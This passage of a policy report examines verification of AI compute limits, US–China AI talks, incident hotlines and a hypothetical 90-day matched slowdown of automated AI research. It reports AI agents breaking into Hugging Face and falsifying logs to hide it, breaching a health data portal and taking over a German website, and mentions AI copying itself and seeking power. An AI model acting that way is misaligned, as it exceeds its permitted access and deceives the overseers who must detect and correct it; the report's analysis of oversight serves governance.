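Two later papers address parts of the technical problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for a cluster's owner to prove that no undeclared work ran on it, but does not address whether the declared work was allowed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses using cloud companies as checkpoints, much as governments use banks to watch for suspicious payments, but notes that an organisation running its own chips has no such intermediary.

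Even a complete record of a cluster's work might not reveal AI self-improvement. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could prevent large-scale training by requiring slow cables. But the agents that do research at OpenAI and Anthropic are finished models, so they could still run. An agent designing a better training method may use power in the same way as one fixing a customer's website. To tell them apart, inspectors might have to read what the agents write, which is what a company most wants to keep secret.

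Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing model is doing dangerous research. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this difficulty to matter much. That judgment is less reassuring now that agents do a growing share of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

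People are probably the best source of information on a rival's new methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so intelligence agencies could follow a good share of them. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) adds that a cheater would have to hide the research as well as the final training run. Both points weaken as AI takes over the research. If a secret project needs 20 people instead of 200, fewer people could be interviewed or might talk. Outside the data centre, the project's only traces might be an ordinary electricity bill and a model that later proves unexpectedly good.

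### MIRI's design

Scher and colleagues propose making the problem manageable by putting nearly all AI chips where inspectors can watch them. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The limit is so low because 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level (see the table above).

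Companies could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Anyone could train a model using fewer than 10²² operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and check that it used only methods from an approved list. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

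The design also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because better methods would gradually make any limit on compute ineffective. Inspectors would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in organisations that might be doing banned work. The ban is the only part of the design that directly addresses algorithmic progress, and it is the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues concede that a small effort on a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

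They also expect trouble finding the chips. Clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to locate and clusters of 10,000 relatively easy, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. Police can search for chips that private owners have failed to report, but that doesn't help if the government is hiding them. Either side could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site within 24 hours, but the coalition's governing council would have to agree unanimously. As the council would start with just the United States and China, each could block inspections of its own sites, which would look bad but wouldn't prove that it was hiding chips.

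Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals of this kind and found that the proposals cover monitoring known chips in more detail than finding hidden ones, which is the part most likely to fail as the necessary clusters shrink. Tracking new chips is more promising, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and only three companies make the memory that goes with them. If tracking worked, a cheat could hide only chips that already existed, and those would wear out or become outdated within a few years.

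Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for their plan. It is also a treaty, with far more intrusive inspections than New START had. For rivals without a treaty, the plan is mainly useful for showing how much access they would have to do without.

### What works now and what needs years

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small sites. Their plan requires special monitoring hardware in data centres, plus one data centre that both sides have checked and trust to analyse confidential records.

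Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run, but warn that a determined state could probably evade the technical layers until there is much more research and testing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip checks that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret. These estimates all depend on somebody doing the work, so the methods won't be ready in five years if nobody does it.

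The ratings in the table are judgements based on these reviews.

| Method | Consent | Quantity of compute | Use of compute | Algorithmic progress | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | None | Good for large sites | Very little | None | In use |
| Chip sales records | None | Good for most chips | None | None | In use |
| Published models and papers | None | Rough | Little | Some, but late | In use |
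| Spies and intercepted messages | None | Varies | Varies | Varies | In use |
| Registers and visits | Voluntary | Good for declared sites | Little | Very little | Possible now |
| Shared test results | Voluntary | None | Little | Some | Possible now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Agreed | Some | Some | Perhaps the best available | Possible now, reliability unknown |
| Network taps, sensors and reruns | Agreed | Good at known sites | Potentially good | Little | Needs years |
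| Checks built into chips | Agreed | Good for chips that have them | Potentially very good | Little | Needs years |

### When better detection makes agreement harder

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) hopes that new tools can make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Daley (2026) is more doubtful, arguing in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks, that the problems of verification interact, so solving one can worsen another.

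Daley imagines that the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a certain number of operations, and to let a joint body monitor it. Neither has to stop anything. Each gets warning of what the other is doing, which both might want if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. AI companies and cloud providers keep records that are hard to falsify, and the joint body compares them with lists of chips and asks for a closer look if something doesn't fit. The trouble develops as follows:

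1. To tell whether a run stayed below the limit, the joint body needs detailed records of how the chips were used.
2. Those records also show how a company works and how quickly its country could mobilise more compute. Better analysis extracts more from them, even years later.
3. The state under inspection therefore hands over less.
4. With less information, the other side is less sure that its rival is complying, and opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
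5. Stricter checks require more detailed records.

The cluster described earlier would take about 12 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. A monthly total of its computing might not distinguish that run from a busy month of serving customers. Hourly records probably would, but they would also show when the company started each experiment and how long it lasted.

Politics shaped a similar argument in 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a seismologist. Opponents of a ban could always point to the chance that a muffled test would go undetected.

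It is less clear that better technology will usually make things worse. The missile-factory sensor that the two sides agreed on for the 1987 treaty made inspection easier to accept. Daley wants AI monitoring to work the same way. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, which he calls "filterability". Researchers have shown how to reduce leaks in a few narrow verification tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody knows whether these methods would work against a hostile government. They also could not limit what that government learned by combining the records with its own intelligence.

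Daley's imagined agreement would also give poor warning of AI self-improvement. It covers large training runs, but a model can gain new abilities without one by spending more computation on each problem. Daley considers training compute a useful sign for now and expects the monitors to need other signs later.

The scientists who designed the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban spent two decades developing and testing their ideas. Daley thinks monitoring for AI has to be ready sooner. He proposes short rounds of testing, which countries could run separately at first, to find out what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

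## What the United States and China have said to each other about AI

The United States and China are far from the joint monitoring that Daley imagines. Since 2024 they have held talks, made statements and agreed to set up an alert line. These exchanges fall into four classes: talk, which is an exchange of views; signals, which are statements or acts that give the other side evidence about a state's intentions; channels, which are standing ways to reach the other government quickly; and limits, which rule out something a state might otherwise do.

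### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

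In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The Lima statement rules out letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader's policy depended on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Both would presumably have kept humans in charge anyway, so the statement was a signal rather than a limit. Either side could have made it without meaning it, because neither can inspect the other's command software. It might still reassure an official who feared that the other side was automating its nuclear forces.

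### The incidents behind the new dialogue

The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to Anthropic's announcement of its bug-finding model Mythos in April 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing the next month to start a new dialogue between their governments.

After several security breaches by AI agents, Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks during Xi's visit in September, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. Reuters found, in a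 story carried by ThePrint, that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in. 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* also quotes him as saying that AI companies could slow their research at any time. He presented a slowdown as the companies' responsibility and did not offer one to China.

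### One dialogue with two names

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and held its first session during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Trump and Xi met that week, both governments announced they would hold another session by the end of November and set up a channel for AI incidents.

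The White House called its AI communication channel with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump prefers that term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's text kept "artificial intelligence", though its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so his use of the term doesn't show that his government expects the kind of system that MAIM is meant to prevent, or that it would fight to stop one.

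The two governments also described different purposes. 玉渊谭天, a Chinese state-media account, listed three aims for the November session in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a shared scale for grading risks, a larger role for other countries, and rules on reporting incidents, with deadlines and some consequence for failing to report. Bessent described more modest aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to warn each other of serious incidents. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

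The dialogue consists only of talks and a communication channel. Some Americans want it to go further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has proposed agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander think this would turn the dialogue into an arms control negotiation before the two sides trust each other enough for one.

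### How an incident channel works

The obvious model is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The following June, the two governments agreed to link their capitals directly. They chose a teleprinter over a telephone so that each leader could write in his own language and the other would have time to translate and think. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain that American planes in the eastern Mediterranean were going to investigate an attack on an American ship. Moscow might otherwise have thought the planes were joining the war.

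The US–Soviet hotline carried messages but did not oblige either side to send them. The two countries' 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war required each to notify the other at once of certain accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI incident channel needs both a way to send messages and a duty to report incidents.

An alert would probably pass through four stages:

1. A company discovers that its system has done something dangerous and tells its government.
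2. The government decides whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.
3. Its officials tell their counterparts what happened, which systems are at risk and how to stop the damage.
4. The other government warns the likely victims and holds off from retaliating while it checks the account.

The first stage, recognising what has happened, may be the slowest. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI says it realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Nobody could have sent a warning by hotline during that week, because the people responsible for sending it did not know what had happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

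If a warning comes late, the victim may draw the wrong conclusion from the silence. Suppose China finds American AI agents inside a hospital network and puts the chance that the attack is deliberate at 40 per cent. It expects Washington to report 80 per cent of accidents promptly, and to pass off 20 per cent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A prompt message would then lower China's estimate to about 14 per cent, while silence would raise it to about 73 per cent. But if companies notice their accidents so slowly that Washington can report only 40 per cent of them promptly, silence should raise the estimate to just 47 per cent. If Washington promised more than the companies could deliver, China might therefore read too much into silence, making a crisis worse.

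The threshold for an alert is also unsettled. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the German one, but involving a Chinese website, would probably qualify under Triolo's standard but might not under Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warning and let officials practise on minor cases, but it would also reveal more about what each country's systems can do, so the trade-off between transparency and security applies here too.

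The channel also needs people to answer it, and Triolo recommends dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Even with a channel in place, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

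### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the same day as their nuclear declaration with Putin. The most specific claim about AI came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own.

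China's account was vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any restriction on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

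Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it extends what he and Biden said in 2024. But nobody has explained what "involved" means. It could mean that a commander approves each strike, or that a commander approves an operation once and software picks the individual targets. Until the two sides choose a meaning, almost any army could claim to comply. The agreement is now a signal, and defining the word could make it a limit, though neither side could easily check how the other's commanders made decisions.

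BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. No known official text from either government uses that phrase. The phrase may loosely describe the agreement about human involvement, so the article is poor evidence of a separate deal.

### Did the November session happen?

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed a second session of the dialogue for 27 November. By 4 December there was no public report that it had taken place. China's commerce ministry had announced that month's farm talks the day after they ended, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*, so it would be unusual for an AI session to go unannounced. The officials may have postponed it, met quietly,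 or counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

The alert channel also seems to have made little progress. The two governments agreed in September to establish it, but after Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore such a channel, with its scope and operation still unclear.

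Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes growing military contacts before the meeting, including slow work on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but mentions no expected result on AI. Trade may also take up much of their time, since the current truce expires on 10 January. A useful result on AI would be a start date for the channel and the names of the offices at each end.

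### Chip controls as a signal

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. Existing rules limited direct sales, but Chinese companies could rent the chips abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

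The rule is a costlier signal than anything the two sides have said to each other, because American companies lose business. But it doesn't show what the United States intends to do with its lead. The United States would restrict chips whether it only wanted to keep advanced AI away from the Chinese military or wanted to dominate China. Chinese officials who already suspect the second motive will probably see the rule as confirmation. Bessent gave them little reason to drop that suspicion when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

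McGuire wants even tighter controls and thinks they are compatible with cooperation on safety. He is probably right about warnings of runaway agents, because such warnings help both countries whoever is ahead. A limit on research is different because China would have to stop while it was behind and trust a government that was trying to keep it there.

The controls may also make future monitoring harder. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are still allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own. If it succeeds, the United States will learn less from American sales records about how much compute China has.

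At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. According to Mint, he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He might want domestic rules but not international ones, which would still leave little room for a joint limit. China's foreign ministry repeated that it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But none of the three aims in 玉渊谭天's list would require Chinese companies to slow their research.

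### Does any of this limit AI self-improvement?

The table tests each exchange, along with the chip rule, by its effect on the research itself.

| Exchange or act | Class | Effect on AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | Signal | None, since it concerns nuclear launch decisions |
| AI dialogue, since September 2026 | Talk | None so far; better tests might delay a model's release, but its developer could still use it for research |
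| Incident channel | Channel, agreed but not known to be working | Indirect at most, if an alert led a company to pause |
| Human involvement in major military action | Signal, described in detail only by Washington | None, since research is not a military operation |
| American chip rule, November 2026 | Signal, and a restriction on the other side | May slow Chinese research, but not American |

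The chip rule is the only item likely to slow anyone's research, but it isn't restraint, because the United States gives up none of its own AI work and China hasn't agreed to it. None of the agreements limits AI self-improvement.

A secret agreement is possible in principle, since the Kennedys' promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey stayed hidden for decades. But the missiles did leave, and there is no comparable sign of restraint in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported during 2026 that AI was doing a growing share of their research. A hidden American promise to hold back would have had to exclude the companies that do most of the research. Chinese research is harder to observe, but Beijing would have little reason to restrain itself while its rival sped up.

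McGuire thinks the United States and China may not be able to agree on much more than the modest results of the September summit, because China is close enough behind in AI to believe it can catch up. Like the hotline, a working alert channel would still be worth having even though it wouldn't limit any weapons, because it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

Slowing research would require each country to make its restraint conditional on the other's, which the dialogue's more cautious supporters want to avoid. MacCarthy and Schonander favour parallel action, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own reasons, regardless of what the other does. That suits an exchange of testing methods, which help whichever country uses them. But a state that fears losing the race has little reason to slow down alone, and in Bunn and Holloway's Cold War cases, conditional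 offers were the most likely to get a response.

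## How a matched slowdown of AI self-improvement could work

Neither the United States nor China has offered to slow AI research if the other does. On 8 September 2026, Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026). If that is his real reason, a limit that China matched would remove it, but no Chinese offer would be enough if he mainly wants the United States to win.

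### The proposals

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on an early version of the idea in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). One of their red lines was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It does not specify how closely people must review what they approve, so a company whose engineers sign off once a week on the work of a thousand agents could claim to comply.

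In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they didn't say what pacing would consist of.

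To fill that gap, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would be dangerous, and at what level. If a company passed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications or making automated research safer. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today. IFP is unsure how much danger there is, and notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026. Its 23 recommendations are therefore mostly preparations that would be useful anyway, such as building a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify. The thresholds still have to be set, which is the hardest part.

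Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that its rival OpenAI would match it. This step lets outsiders see more of the research but doesn't slow it.

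China Books Review's *Before parity*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, suggests a "defensive catch-up period". When a new model was far enough ahead of the best existing ones, its developer's country would hold back while others repaired the weaknesses the model could exploit. China would promise to do the same if one of its models took the lead. Anthropic did something similar when it initially gave Mythos only to selected institutions so that they could fix their software. But Anthropic could still use Mythos in its own research, and a catch-up period would slow AI self-improvement only if it covered that use.

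On the Chinese side, Li Yan, who directs technology and cybersecurity research at the state-linked institute CICIR, proposes that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. She also wants limits on military uses of AI, and international rules that cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines.

| Proposal | What it would slow | Does it need a treaty? |
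|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red line | AI improving itself without human approval | Not as a declaration; probably yes as an inspected ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | No |
| IFP's thresholds | Research above a level still to be set | Not for the preparations; a lasting limit between rivals might |
| Amodei's three steps | The pace of leading companies, then of countries | Not for the evaluators; perhaps for the global step |
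| Defensive catch-up period | Use of a model that is far ahead | No, two parallel pledges would do |
| Li Yan's notifications and exercises | Nothing directly | No |

### The pauses of 2026 as signals

OpenAI and Anthropic have come closest to a slowdown so far. Each stopped some of its work after its models broke into other organisations' systems. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

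| Company | What it said it halted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

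As far as is publicly known, no rival or foreign government could check any of this. According to OpenAI's own figures, its agents were doing a large share of its shorter research tasks in October. The September pause therefore either was brief or did not cover all the agents that do research, and an outsider can't tell which.

The pauses also don't meet the test for a tacit understanding, because neither company appears to have stopped in response to the other. Each had a security problem to fix. The Center for American Progress notes that neither adopted a formal pause, and that both largely restarted after the summer incidents once they had strengthened their safeguards. No Chinese company is known to have stopped anything in response.

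A pause of this kind costs money, but China can learn little from it about American intentions, because a company that hoped to dominate the world would also stop training a model that kept escaping. The pauses do show that a leading developer can stop large training runs within weeks and survive commercially. They also give the United States something to discuss with China. Helen Toner of CSET, quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks that honestly showing China what American researchers are seeing is a good way to influence it. A technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in would take little effort and might persuade Chinese officials that the danger is real.

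### A 90-day limit, worked through

Suppose the leaders of both countries are worried enough to try a matched limit. They want it to last 90 days and cover the largest automated research runs, in which agents choose and launch their own experiments.

They first have to decide where to draw the line. A ban on all automated research would be the clearest limit, but agents already write most of Anthropic's new code, so no company could obey it without stopping most of its work. They could instead bar agents from running their own experiments on any cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. The number is round, and satellites can usually find clusters of that size unless someone has hidden them. The limit is also generous, since a cluster right at it could do about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, about 25 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. Companies could also keep serving customers and running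 large experiments that people had designed.

The American president then announces that American companies will observe the limit for 90 days, as long as Chinese companies do too. Going first would partly meet a condition Beijing set in August, when the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States prove any rules were equally effective against its own companies. The president would want the companies' agreement beforehand, because his legal power to stop research inside a private company is doubtful.

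The first step has to be visible. An American company could switch off a cluster of 100,000 chips that its agents had been using and keep it off for the whole period. Satellites with thermal cameras would detect the cluster cooling, much as American satellites once showed that work had stopped on the missile defences near Moscow. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $430 million. IFP would rather use the chips for products, which is far cheaper, but the building would stay warm and China would have to trust the company's claim that its agents were no longer using them.

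China has to respond with a meaningful concession. It has fewer advanced chips and possibly no automated research run above the limit, so a promise to observe the limit might not require it to change anything. The Soviet Union offered to renounce neutron bombs when it had none, and the offer failed for the same reason. China could instead disclose the locations of its largest clusters or delay the release of a powerful model.

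A matched slowdown would probably fail under present policies. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that China rejected US calls to slow AI development in September, even as its minister of state security listed six main risks from AI.

If China did agree, each side would have to watch the other, which is the weakest part of the plan. Satellites could confirm that the cluster was cold, but the company might have moved its agents to a data centre that also serves customers. Ten teams of agents on 9,000 chips each would each stay within the limit but together use nearly as many chips as the cluster that was switched off. Counting all of a company's automated research together would close that loophole, but outsiders would need records that companies don't want to share.

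The short period limits the damage from cheating. Suppose the limit holds research to 1.5 times today's pace. The table shows how many more months of progress, at today's pace, a state that cheated without being caught would make than one that complied.

| Pace without the limit (today = 1) | Gain from cheating for 90 days | Gain from cheating for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 months | 6 months |
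| 3 | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 7.5 months | 30 months |

If a lasting lead takes 24 months of progress, as in the earlier example, no state could get one by cheating for only 90 days at any of these paces. But the benefit of honest restraint is as small as the gain from cheating. At a pace of 2, the limit gives both countries an extra month and a half to prepare.

Now suppose that on day 40 an American satellite finds that an undeclared Chinese data centre has become much hotter. American analysts had put the chance of cheating at 20 per cent. They think such a rise in heat is 60 per cent likely if China is cheating and 15 per cent likely if it isn't, since a company might have launched a popular product. Their estimate of the chance of cheating rises to 50 per cent.

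The United States should first ask China for records. Suppose an honest China would provide convincing records 80 per cent of the time, and a cheating China could fake them 30 per cent of the time. Convincing records would lower the chance of cheating to about 27 per cent, and a refusal would raise it to about 78 per cent. Even after a refusal, the United States could wait, because at a pace of 2, cheating for the remaining 50 days would gain China less than a month of progress. The United States could restart part of its own work as a warning and refuse to renew the limit unless China explained. At a pace of 4, China would gain about four months over the same 50 days, and waiting would be much harder to defend.

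If the incident channel existed, it would be the natural place to ask. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports Triolo's view that such a channel could be useful when tensions are high, but that whether it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A rehearsal like the one Li Yan suggests would help both governments learn what a normal false alarm looks like.

On day 90 the limit should end unless both leaders renew it. An automatic end lets either side leave without accusing the other, and it forces both to decide whether the monitoring worked. They should agree at the start on conditions for renewal, such as each side having explained every alarm, or a new method of checking having passed a test. Otherwise the officials and companies that most want to resume will make the decision. The companies will also have new chips and postponed experiments to run,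 so if the limit ends, research could briefly speed up on day 91 and use up some of the time gained.

### Companies do the work

No president can halt private research as easily as Bush withdrew nuclear weapons in 1991. American companies can't easily agree to slow down either, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. This may be why Anthropic has asked for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as verifiable.

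Washington has power over AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them from the market for weeks. But a government can more easily see whether a product is on sale than whether AI agents are running experiments inside the company that made it.

The Chinese government has more control over its companies, but those companies want automated research too. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

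A company that fears its competitors more than it fears a foreign country might even welcome a limit that applied to all of them. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators suggests that companies can quickly copy each other's restraint when it requires little sacrifice. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly offered to give up its largest research runs if the other does.

### The leader's loss and the follower's suspicion

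Some people in each country think a slowdown would benefit the other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed while it sped up. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a China Daily editorial called the appeals from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

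Both could be right, but about different limits. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. A limit that slowed both countries equally would preserve that lead, which is what the Chinese editorial objects to. A limit on the largest research runs might bind only American companies. If it did, at the paces used above (2 without the limit and 1.5 with it), the United States would lose a month and a half of its lead every 90 days, and the whole lead within a year. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

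The leading country can accept a short limit but has good reason to refuse an open-ended one. A lead also makes it safer to slow down first, which is one reason IFP wants tighter chip controls as well as joint work with China. But the controls make the offer to work together look insincere. Amodei also calls for global cooperation, but Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that he wants measures that would slow China enough to widen the American lead. A Chinese official who read both proposals could reasonably conclude that mainly China was meant to slow down.

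### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts enforce treaties, whereas the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey. They compare this to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct under Cold War agreements. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong example in their favour.

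The argument about the courts is weaker against a matched limit, because such a limit isn't a treaty. No judge could hold American companies to the limit after China had broken it, and the president could end it in a day. But cheating would still come to light more easily in the United States than in China. An American company that broke the limit would have to worry about journalists, former employees and Congress. A Chinese company working with its government would have much less to fear. The United States would therefore need better intelligence than China to be equally confident that the other was complying.

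Dodge and Hochberg also say that meaningful verification of AI is impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a hacking campaign. They are mostly right about verifying what models do, but they go too far in denying that processing power can be inspected or capped, because inspectors can count chips at a declared site.

The claim that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it plans to exploit such controls is weak. China favours international AI institutions in which it has a large role. But it refused a slowdown in September, which was a good time to accept one if it thought a slowdown would help it catch up.

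### Before parity

*Before parity* concludes from the Soviet example that credible talks on controlling AI won't be possible until China has comparable systems. Weaker states tend to refuse limits that would keep them weak. But the Soviet Union proposed the 1958 nuclear test halt when its arsenal was far smaller than the American one, and the United States joined that year. China Books Review itself recommends reciprocal pledges before China catches up, so the argument counts mainly against ambitious deals.

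Chinese officials appear to take the danger seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes an official safety framework from 2025 that covers the risk of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, after which the AI might copy itself and seek power. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi calling for constantly improved measures "to forestall loss of control". In May 2026, after visiting China, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren reported in *Ahead of Beijing* that they had found a basis for structured talks on the subject. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, says the two countries are beginning to agree that AI safety is important.

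Very little of this is support for slowing down. The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but did not call for slower research. One exception is China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who wants safety to come first. The newspaper notes that his views are not necessarily its own. MIRI and the three American visitors also went looking for signs of agreement because they want a deal. China may well be ready to discuss loss of control before it catches up, but there is much less reason to think it would accept a limit.

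### Third countries and open models

If the United States and China slowed down, others might catch up, but this matters little over 90 days. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, the computing needed for a given result falls by about a quarter in that time, which would not bring a company with a few thousand chips to the frontier. Over two years it falls to a ninth of its starting level, and a limit on only two countries would start to lose much of its effect.

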